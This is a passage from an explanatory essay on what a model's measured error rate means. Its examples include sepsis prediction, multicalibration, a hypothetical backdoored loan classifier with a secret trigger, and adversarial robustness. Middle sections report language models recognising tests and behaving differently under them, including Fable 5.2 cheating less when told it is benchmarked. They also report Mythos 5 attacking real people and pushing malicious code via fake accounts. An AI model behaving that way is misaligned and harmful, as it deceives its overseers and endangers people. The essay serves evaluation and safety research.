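The choice matters because a warning is useful only if it comes before the doctor has noticed the sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when another Michigan team restricted it to data from before any treatment or test. The model had apparently learned partly from signs that doctors were already worried. Other hospitals got different results, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of this first version.

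Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the scores it produced in live use during 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version beat the old one in all four systems, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86 was about right. To compare the systems, the researchers set the alert level in each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

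| Health system | AUC | Alert level (0 to 100) that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

A score of 20 would have set off an alarm at Michigan but not at the other three. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's alert level, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues suspect that the model is better at recognising patients who arrive with sepsis than those who develop it in hospital, whose cases tend to be more complicated. The share of cases that began in the emergency department was 72% at Emory and 39% at Michigan.

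The last column shows why it matters which patients a score covers. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out people who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these were almost a third of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the cases that the researchers included there, but only about 42% of all cases if the excluded ones are counted as missed.

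### Validation with an expiry date

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that we should expect a model's performance to vary, because patients and ways of measuring (down to the make of scanner) differ from place to place and change over time. In their view, a successful test in a second hospital shows only how the model performed in that hospital in that year. They advise against ever calling a model "externally valid".

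Hospitals that follow the same admission rules for a study can still have quite different patients. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of the patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. A model's performance also depends on how much patients differ from one another, because similar patients are harder to rank. For 104 models of cardiovascular disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 on the original data to 0.64 on new patients. About a third of that fall disappeared once researchers allowed for the new patients being more alike, so that part reflected a harder task rather than worse models.

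The clearest example of change over time is EuroSCORE, which predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, better surgery had cut deaths to 2.8%, but the model predicted 7.6%. Its AUC showed no systematic decline, staying between 0.79 and 0.85, because the model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. Anyone who checked only the AUC would have missed that the predicted death rate had become nearly three times the actual one.

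Acting on a model's predictions can make them look wrong. If doctors treat the patients it flags and the treatment works, fewer of those patients fall ill, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk.

Engineers certify bridges without being able to prove that they will hold tomorrow, so a lack of proof is not enough reason to reject a model. Van Calster and colleagues concede that good results from dozens of varied places would be reassuring, though not a guarantee. But they also point out that performance has varied whenever researchers looked in several places. For one model of death from Covid-19, data from 24 groups of patients implied that in a new group the ratio of actual to predicted deaths could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89. That range is too wide to certify the model as engineers certify a bridge. Van Calster and colleagues advise testing a model locally before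 using it and continuing to check it afterwards. The bank should therefore date its specification, and anyone who calls a model "validated" should state where and when it was tested.

### Accuracy within groups

Retesting in every new place is expensive, and a lender has to wait years for the outcomes. A model whose accuracy carries over to untested populations would be better. Fairness research has produced a partial way to get one.

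Suppose a bank uses a program to predict each loan applicant's risk of default. The program is calibrated if its predictions match the outcomes on average, so that about 20% of the applicants it gives a risk of 20% do default. Now suppose that half of the bank's self-employed applicants have audited accounts and default 5% of the time, while the other half have none and default 35% of the time. A program that gives them all a risk of 20% is calibrated for the self-employed as a group but wrong about both halves. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that a lender can discriminate in this way, by judging the qualified members of a group on the group's average.

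Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a stated collection. The groups may overlap, and there can be a huge number of them, such as every group defined by four entries on the form. The collection can't include every conceivable group, because accuracy for all of them would amount to perfect prediction, which no limited set of past loans could support. To build such a predictor, an algorithm searches the collection for a group whose predictions are too high or too low on average, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more such groups.

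Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, showed that this also helps with new populations. They use a slightly weaker condition. For a predictor $\tilde p$ and every function $c$ in a collection $\mathcal{C}$,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(X)\,(Y - \tilde p(X))\big]\,\big| \le \alpha$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. If $c$ is 1 for florists and 0 for everyone else, the condition limits how far the predictions for florists can be off in total. But $c$ can also be a weight that counts some people more than others, and a change of population is a change of weights. Let $w(x)$ be how many times more common an application $x$ is in the new population (the target) than in the old one (the source). Then

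$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[Y - \tilde p(X)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[w(X)\,(Y - \tilde p(X))\big]$$

If $w$ belongs to the collection, the right-hand side is at most $\alpha$ in size, so the average prediction in the new population is nearly correct, even though nobody considered that population during training. If $w$ only resembles a member of the collection, the possible error grows with the mismatch. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) shows that multicalibration itself also carries over to the new population to some extent.

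Kim and colleagues tried this on two American health surveys. They trained predictors of death within 15 years on 20,050 adults from one survey, and used them to estimate the death rate among the 19,738 people in the other. The death rate was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, so reusing the first survey's rate gave an error of 10.1 percentage points. An ordinary predictor reduced this to 1.1 points and a multicalibrated one to 0.5. The standard statistical method, which reweights the first survey to look like the second and has to be redone for each new population, was off by 2.4 points. The multicalibrated predictor did less well for people aged 18 to 24, with an error of 1.8 points when the true rate was only 2.2%.

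A bank could use the same method to estimate its classifier's error rate on new applicants. It would train a second, multicalibrated predictor of $Y$, where $Y$ is 1 if the classifier got a loan wrong. When the bank opens a branch in a fishing town, it can run this predictor on the applications there to estimate the error rate without waiting to see who repays.

The derivation depends on the large assumption that the relationship between $X$ and $Y$ stays the same. The mix of applications may change, but people who fill in identical forms must be equally likely to default in both populations. A recession would violate this assumption, and so would a new definition of default, much as two definitions of sepsis led to different verdicts on Epic's model.

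### Groups too rare to protect

Multicalibration might seem able to deal with Snoogle's backdoor if the groups included the altered applications. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues even consider a collection that contains every group a reasonably small circuit can recognise. A network that checks for a 128-bit secret is such a circuit, so the bank would not have to know the secret for its collection to include the altered applications.

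The applications that activate the backdoor are too small a group for the algorithm to learn about. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require every group to make up at least some fraction $\gamma$ of the population, because the algorithm learns about a group from its members in the data. The data must contain about $1/\gamma$ past loans to include one member. That is 100 loans for a group that makes up 1% of applicants, and more than $10^{38}$ for the applications that activate the backdoor.

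Kim and colleagues' version of the condition sets no minimum group size, but a predictor can satisfy it without having learned anything about a group this small. Let $c$ be 1 for the altered applications and 0 for the rest. Even if the predictor is completely wrong about every altered application, the left-hand side of the condition is at most $2^{-128}$, which is below any tolerance anyone would choose.

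The result about new populations fails for the same reason. If a tenth of next year's applicants use Snoogle's service, altered applications become about $3.4 \times 10^{37}$ times as common as before. Multiplying that weight by the old frequency of $2^{-128}$ gives 0.1, so mistakes too rare to detect in the old population can shift the error rate in the new one by ten percentage points. No collection of weights that the bank could fit to its data would include one nearly that large. The assumption about $X$ and $Y$ would also fail. A request for 15,037 has no bearing on repayment among people who apply unaided, but among Snoogle's customers it marks someone who expected a refusal.

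### One applicant, many populations

Even without an adversary, it is not clear which population's error rate applies to a particular person. Suppose the woman who runs a seasonal business has been a customer of the bank for over twenty years. The classifier misclassified 5% of the 10,000 people in the test. It misclassified 30 of the 200 who ran seasonal businesses, or 15%, but only 5 of the 500 who had been customers for more than twenty years, or 1%. If she asks how likely the classifier is to be wrong about her, the bank could answer 5%, 15% or 1%.

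The test included six people who are like her in both respects, and the classifier was wrong about one of them. A standard 95% confidence interval for the error rate in this group runs from 0.4% to 64%, which includes all three earlier answers. A group that resembled her more closely would contain fewer people, and a group that resembled her in every respect would contain only her.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek says it arises whenever the probability of something changes with how one classifies it. He argues that every rival to the frequency account of probability has its own version of the problem, including the account that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, though many people think it affects only those who define probability as a frequency. So the bank would still face the problem if it called its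 5% a degree of belief.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, accept that data alone cannot settle the matter for one person, but argue that it becomes easier when a model makes predictions about many people. Suppose two models are both right on average in every group the bank has checked, but disagree about 2,000 applicants. One model gives these applicants a 5% risk of default and the other gives them 20%. The bank can treat them as a new group to check, lend to a random sample of them, and see how many default. If 18% do, the first model was wrong about the group and the bank can correct it. Repeating this removes the large disagreements, so the bank never has to choose between two equally well-supported models that treat a substantial share of its customers differently.

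This improves on the older discussion, which mostly dealt with one person at a time, but it works only if the models disagree about enough people for somebody to collect the outcomes. Snoogle's classifier and an honestly trained one that differs only in lacking the backdoor would disagree about a fraction $2^{-128}$ of the people who apply unaided, so the bank would never find the group on which to compare them.

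The man who asks for 15,037 also belongs to more than one population. He is one of the bank's applicants, for whom the classifier is wrong 5% of the time. He is also one of the people who should be refused but have paid Snoogle for an approval, and the classifier is always wrong about them. The bank can tell from its records only that he belongs to the first group.

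## Conditions of use, including being tested

Even if the bank knew exactly which people a claim covers, it would not know how often the classifier will be wrong about them, because that also depends on the conditions of use, which can differ even for the same person. A florist may type her income into the website, or write it on a paper form that a clerk misreads, mistaking a 1 for a 7. The bank may let her apply once or ten times. It may refuse anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%, or only those above 20%.

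One can separate conditions from population by fixing the list of people and asking what could still change the result. If the classifier does badly because the applicants are unlike past borrowers, the bank needs new test data, but if the cause is clerks misreading handwriting, it needs a better form.

### Photographs taken in poor light

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes, and it can cause blindness. To screen for it, a nurse photographs the back of each eye and a specialist grades the photograph. Google built a deep learning system to do the grading. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm of this kind with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The comparison included only "gradable" photographs, leaving out any that were too poor to judge.

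In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the system in use at eleven Thai clinics by observing and interviewing nurses. They found that the surroundings and the way people worked affected its performance. Freiesleben and Grote recount that the system had matched certified ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many of the clinics' photographs because of poor lighting.

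Freiesleben and Grote class this as a shift in the distribution of the data, which is correct if the population consists of photographs. But if it consists of patients, the system can fail without any change in the population, since the same patient's eye can be gradable in one room and ungradable in the next. Treating the population as patients is more useful to a clinic, because it suggests darkening the room or buying a better camera before retraining the model.

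An accuracy figure for gradable photographs leaves out the patients whose photographs the system rejects. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, and the system rejects the photographs of 200 and is right about 95% of the rest. It has given a correct result to 760 patients, or 76%. What happens to the other 200 depends on the clinic's procedure. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a later Thai study of 7,651 patients, in which the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. An ungradable photograph was one of the grounds for referring a patient, and specialists also checked every image. Under those rules, a patient with an unreadable photograph has to make an extra trip. If a clinic used the same system but sent such patients home, some of them could lose their sight.

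### One try or sixteen

The number of tries is also a condition of use. It matters especially for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they usually choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much this matters on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with four close variants of one task. The researchers, who work at Google, put every question to 18 models six times. If a model is right on $c$ of the six tries, the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all right is

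$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on a single try, but only 5/15, or 33%, when four tries must all be right. The strictest measure multiplies this chance across the four questions in a family, so it requires all 16 answers to be right.

The table gives averages for the five models that did best on the strictest measure.

| What counts as success | Average of the five best models | What a seller may say about these questions |
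|---|---|---|
| One answer to one question is right | 96.9% | "About 97 in 100 single answers are right." |
| Four answers to the same question are all right | 95.5% | "A question gets four right answers in a row about 96% of the time." |
| All 16 answers in a family are right | 85.8% | "About 86% of tasks come out right every time, over four variants and four tries at each." |
| At least one of the 16 answers is right | 100% | "The model can do every one of these tasks, if someone else picks out a right answer." |

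The 97% figure alone doesn't establish that the model is dependable, nor does the 86% figure alone establish that it gets one answer in seven wrong. Repeating the same question accounts for little of the fall from 97% to 86%. Most of it comes from also requiring correct answers to all four variants, which tests the range of cases the model can handle more than the conditions of use.

If mistakes were spread randomly across tries, the five models would get only about 60% of families entirely right, since $0.969^{16} \approx 0.60$. They do better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. Across all the models, about half the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model missed on all six tries, where asking again would not have helped.

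Which figure a buyer needs depends on how the answers are used. Someone who asks one question and reads the reply needs the first. A company that runs the same step thousands of times a night with nobody checking is closer to needing the third. The fourth suits a programmer who can test each answer and throw away the bad ones. But when a model controls access to something, extra tries help people who shouldn't get it. If a language model that decides on loans has a 3% chance of wrongly approving a certain application on each independent try, an applicant who may submit it 20 times has a 46% chance of getting the money.

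Many models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before answering, and this can also affect their scores. On the strictest measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 80.5% at high effort to 63.1% at low effort, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 67.6% to 35.3%, while Gemini 4 Neon hardly changed. A seller who quotes the high-effort score but supplies the model at low effort has therefore quoted a score for different conditions.

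These figures don't measure error rates on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a small panel of models had failed it, so the same models would probably do better on ordinary requests. People answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time. Nobody asked them the same question four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

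### The assumption behind every test

Being tested is a condition of use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) identifies a central assumption of testing, that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in ordinary use. The simplest form of this assumption is that a model treats an input the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

Write $R_{\text{test}}$ for the bank's expected error rate under test and $R_{\text{use}}$ for the rate in ordinary use, with the same population and everything else equal. Then

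$$R_{\text{use}} = R_{\text{test}} + (R_{\text{use}} - R_{\text{test}})$$

A test score estimates the first term on the right. Test data carry no information about the term in brackets, because they include no cases from actual use. People who treat the score as an estimate of $R_{\text{use}}$ assume that this term is zero, usually without noticing.

Suppose Snoogle runs the classifier on its own servers. The bank tests it by sending 10,000 old applications in one night, whereas customers' applications arrive one at a time. Snoogle could use a model with a 5% error rate for large batches and one that is cheaper to run, with a 20% error rate, for single applications. The bank would then measure an error rate of about 5%, and a larger test would make that estimate more precise without detecting the 20% error rate on customers' applications.

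A program can behave differently under test only if something distinguishes the test from ordinary use. If the bank runs the classifier on its own computers and gives it only the entries on the form, any such difference must be in those entries. The bank can remove dates and other signs that the data is old. It is then fairly safe to assume that the classifier will behave the same in use as in testing, because the same program gives the same output for the same input, unless it chooses at random.

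The bank can also check the assumption directly. It saves a month of live applications and the decisions on them, resubmits the same applications as a test, and compares the two sets of decisions. Any difference is a warning, so the bank doesn't have to wait to see who repays. Snoogle could defeat the check by storing its earlier answers and repeating them, though that would take deliberate effort.

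Tests are harder to hide from language models, because these models read whole conversations and documents. A scenario with an invented company and a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat may look like a test to a model, as it would to a person.

A program that behaves well only when it recognises a test can fail in every ordinary case. If somebody measures ordinary use, such a program is much easier to catch than one with a planted trigger, which fails only in rare cases.

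### Cars that recognised the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in nearly half a million Volkswagen diesel cars in the United States could detect the official emissions test. The car stands on rollers during the test and nobody steers, so the position of the steering wheel was one clue. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but only for laboratory conditions. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring emissions while driving cars on ordinary roads.

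American law calls such software a defeat device. This is a control that "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions one can reasonably expect in normal driving, unless an exception applies. That is the core of the definitions for both cars, in section 86.1803-01 of title 40 of the federal regulations, and heavy-duty vehicles, in eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*. The motorcycle rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defeat devices, prohibition*, describes the control as any element of the design that senses something, such as temperature, speed or gear, to switch or adjust part of the emission control system.

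Under these definitions, a control can be a defeat device even if it cannot detect a test and its maker did not intend to deceive. For example, a control that weakens the system on cold mornings could count even if its designer never thought about the laboratory. The rule for nonroad engines in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defeat devices* begins with a device that senses when the engine is outside normal test conditions, then includes the broader kind.

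The motorcycle rule lets a control weaken the system in three cases: if the official test substantially includes the conditions in which it does so, if protecting the vehicle against damage or accident justifies it, or if the control does no more than starting or warming up the engine requires. The rule for cars has similar exceptions and another for emergency vehicles, but none of them covered what Volkswagen had done.

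The definition of a defeat device is meant to cover poor performance that the test would miss, so it makes an exception for conditions included in the test. If the test includes driving uphill and a car pollutes more on hills, the result already reflects the extra pollution, and a buyer or regulator who relies on it is not misled. If the car pollutes too much, it fails the test.

A companion rule in eCFR lets the regulator look for such a device outside the standard test, by testing vehicles in any conditions reasonably expected in normal use. If the regulator decides to investigate a design, the manufacturer must show that the design contains no forbidden strategy. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) describes this as showing that the design does not "unnecessarily reduce" the effectiveness it showed in the official tests.

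The bank could put a similar clause in its contract, requiring that the classifier's error rate in normal use not exceed its rate in the test, except in listed circumstances. Snoogle might list a server failure, during which the system would pass every application to a human. This exception would be honest because the bank could plan for it. The clause would forbid using one model for batches and another for customers, but it would not clearly forbid a planted trigger that does nothing in normal use until someone with the secret sets it off.

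### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the test, but language models can often recognise tests without being programmed to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It sometimes shows in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) gives the example "This appears to be a test."

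In June 2026 Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in its model Claude Mythos 5, which the model does not always voice. Its report on Claude Sonnet 5 gave a significantly higher rate of voiced awareness than in earlier models. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* repeats figures that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, supplied for Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting the times a model voices suspicion can therefore badly underestimate how often it recognises a test.

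Anthropic also checks its models' internals for signs that they are aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from automated audits, a judge scored the internal evidence as linking the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

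How often models voice awareness depends heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found voiced awareness extremely rare, but notes that models are probably sometimes aware without revealing it.

Some evaluators have decided that their results are unusable when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model had often recognised them as tests and Anthropic did not trust that it would behave the same way in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment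 of another model for a similar reason.

### From suspicion to a change in behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic's report, cheema notes, gives almost no estimate of the size or even the direction of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's behaviour changes little when it says that it is being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

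A model may cheat less when it suspects a test without suspicion being the cause. If it cheats in 2% of the tests it suspects and 10% of the others, suspicion may have restrained it, or the tests that looked artificial may have offered weaker temptations. The rate of suspicion in ordinary use also matters, because a model that suspects a test in 43% of audits and 43% of real conversations has not distinguished the two, even if suspicion changes its behaviour.

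Better evidence comes from keeping the task fixed and changing only what the model is told about being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one added line and one task because such measurements are expensive. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave well. Still, the large fall is evidence that being told about a test can change what this model does, which a count of suspicious remarks could not show.

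A model might also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If that belief caused the attacks, the test overstated how badly the model would treat people it believed were real. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

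Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of being evaluated. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, while one that depends on awareness of being evaluated may disappear there. A seller with only the test results can truthfully say that the newer model behaved better under test, but needs measurements from ordinary use to say more.

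## Naming the adversary

An adversary chooses an input because the model will get it wrong, unlike poor lighting or clerical errors, which alter inputs regardless of how the model will respond. The adversary can also submit the same rare kind of input every time, so the average error on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to the damage. Security researchers therefore also use the robust error, which is the error rate when an adversary may alter each input within stated limits.

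Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, set the two quantities side by side. In the notation used for the bank, they are

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(X)} \ell(f(x'), Y)\Big]$$

where $B(X)$ is the set of forms within reach of someone whose honest form would be $X$. The expected error depends only on the applicants' honest forms. To find the robust error, the bank checks every form that each applicant could have submitted, and counts the applicant as an error if even one of those forms gets the wrong decision. It still averages over people, but it no longer matters how rarely anyone would fill in the bad form by chance. If the honest form is itself within reach, the robust error can't be lower than the expected error.

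The blank specification put the maximum outside the error rate. The two versions agree if an "action" in the blank specification means a complete plan for altering every application.

Treating the right answer $Y$ as fixed when the form changes is an assumption about the limits $B(X)$. The assumption is safe if $B(X)$ allows a new email address, but not if it allows someone to pay off a credit card, which makes them a better borrower.

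### From 1% to 99%

Suppose a classifier is right about every loan application except those where the requested amount ends in 37, and all endings from 00 to 99 are equally common. Its expected error is 1%. Now suppose each applicant can change the amount by up to $49, which is too little to affect whether they will repay. Someone who wanted $15,000 can ask for $15,037, and someone who wanted $8,062 can ask for $8,037. The robust error is 99%, because everyone can reach an amount ending in 37 except applicants whose original amount ends in 87, who are $50 away from the nearest one.

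If applicants may alter the amount by up to $k$ dollars, for $k$ up to 49, the robust error is $(2k+1)\%$, which is 11% for $5 and 41% for $20. The classifier is the same throughout, so a robust error can't be interpreted without the limit.

The maximum covers every form within reach, even if nobody knows which one works. The formula therefore gives a robust error near 100% both for the 37, which applicants could discover by trial and error, and for a planted exploit, which may be useless to anyone without the key. Accounting for what the adversary knows requires restricting $B(X)$ to the forms that this adversary could find.

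### Almost every input is near a mistake

The example is contrived because the mistakes are spaced so that nearly every application is close to one. Something similar can happen naturally with long inputs. In the MIT lecture notes that retell the loan story, Choi and Wu give the argument for $n$-bit inputs.

If we choose each of $n = 10{,}000$ bits by tossing a fair coin, only about 0.8% of strings have exactly 5,000 ones. But most strings are close to one of these balanced strings. The number of ones has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2 = 50$, so about 95% of strings have between 4,900 and 5,100 ones and can be balanced by flipping at most 100 bits. By comparison, two random strings differ in about 5,000 places.

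Talagrand's inequality extends this to sets of any shape. Let $E$ be the error region, the set of strings that the classifier gets wrong, and let $\mu(E)$ be its probability. Let $E_b$ contain every string that is within $b$ flips of $E$. Then

$$\mu(E_b) \ge 1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu(E)}$$

If the classifier errs on 1% of strings, the right-hand side is negative until $b$ reaches about $2.1\sqrt{n}$, or 215 flips. It then climbs quickly, reaching 98.8% at $3\sqrt{n}$, or 300 flips. So from almost every string, an adversary who may flip 3% of the bits can reach a string that the classifier gets wrong. If the flips leave the right answer unchanged, the robust error is at least 98.8%.

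Making the classifier more accurate helps surprisingly little. If it errs on one string in a million instead of one in a hundred, the inequality takes effect at 372 flips instead of 215.

The argument assumes a product distribution, in which each bit is independent of the others. Real inputs rarely have this property, since income goes with occupation on a loan form and neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to match. Choi and Wu leave open whether the result extends to other distributions, but it doesn't extend to all of them. The bank's customers might, for example, come in 100 equally common types, whose forms differ from one another in thousands of bits. A classifier that was wrong about only one type would have an expected error of 1%, yet the other 99 types could be thousands of flips away from any mistake. Even for independent bits, the argument covers almost every input but not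 all, and it proves that a nearby mistake exists without showing how to find it.

The argument has some experimental support. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe earlier work on an artificial high-dimensional dataset, where an adversary could reliably find mistakes even when the model erred on fewer than one input in 100 million. They add that nobody had shown such a tight link between ordinary error and robustness for images. So the argument makes nearby mistakes plausible for a real classifier but doesn't prove they exist.

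### The rules of the game

Gilmer and colleagues treat an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender. They ask anyone who claims to have made a model safer to state the rules of that game: the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, which inputs the attacker may submit, and who moves first.

The adversary's goal can greatly change the error rate. Robust error counts any mistake as a success for the adversary, but a loan applicant wants an approval. If applicants can alter the amount by up to $50, the classifier that fails on amounts ending in 37 has a robust error of 100%. If 80% of applicants would repay and fill in the form honestly, the bank wrongly refuses 1% of them. If the other 20% would not repay and all know the trick, the bank wrongly approves all of them. Its overall error rate is then 20.8%, which is terrible but far below the robust error.

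The attacker may know the model's weights and training data, or may only be able to submit inputs and see the answers. In the second case, the number of tries allowed also matters.

The defender's problem depends on who moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the attacks will be of a recognisable kind, and the defender can collect examples and train on them. If the defender moves first, the model has to withstand any attack the rules allow. Spammers and spam filter developers take turns, so a filter that stops this year's tricks can be useful even if it will fail next year.

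For permitted inputs, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases.

| Permitted input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so little that nobody can tell | They found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
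| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Getting past a face-recognition camera in disguise while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

The man who cannot repay is a content-constrained attacker. He can put anything on his form as long as it is a loan application in his name and passes the bank's checks, and it doesn't have to stay close to an original form. The checks therefore strongly affect the size of $B(X)$. If the bank asks for payslips, he can no longer submit many of the false forms, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

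### Small changes and real attackers

Most research on defences in the 2010s used none of these realistic games. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers followed the same rules. The attacker receives a random input, usually a photograph, and may change it by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$. Papers most often measure the change with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel. A typical limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

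Many of these papers presented their defences as security measures, but Gilmer and colleagues could find no real attackers who have to keep their changes to an image within such a limit. In a popular example, an attacker puts subtle marks on a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it, but putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. The limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most photographs it counts as a large change.

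Gilmer and colleagues tested a model for recognising handwritten digits whose defence had survived many attacks under the usual rules. When they altered only the background of each picture, leaving the digit readable, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries.

An even simpler attack is to submit unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences raised the error rate on these inputs, which made this attack easier.

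The usual reply is that resistance to small changes is necessary, though not sufficient. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defends the old rules this way, and adds that a fixed limit let researchers compare methods. The argument holds when a real attacker can also make small changes, because a model that fails against an attacker limited to them will fail against one with more options. But a defence can meet the necessary condition by giving up ordinary accuracy, which may leave the model weaker against an attacker who tries many inputs. So the reply justifies studying small changes, but not telling a bank that a model is secure because it passed a test of them.

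Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, wrote a passage dissenting from part of the criticism. He argued that the total number of mistakes usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them on other models. He thought the choice between a defended and an undefended model should depend on an estimate of the conditions of actual use, because it is too optimistic to assume there is never an attacker and too pessimistic to assume there always is.

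### Attacks give only a lower bound

An ordinary test score can overestimate or underestimate the expected error, but a measured robust error, sampling error aside, can only be too low. The tester has to search for the worst input within reach of each test case. If the search fails, the model gets credit for resisting an attack that a better search might have found. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work showed to be weaker than reported. They note that computing this kind of robustness exactly is NP-hard in general, which means no efficient method is known or expected.

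A reader can sometimes spot a bad measurement without running any tests. An attacker who knows the model's weights can do anything an attacker without them can, so if a model appears to resist the better-informed attacker more often, the tester's search for attacks was too weak.

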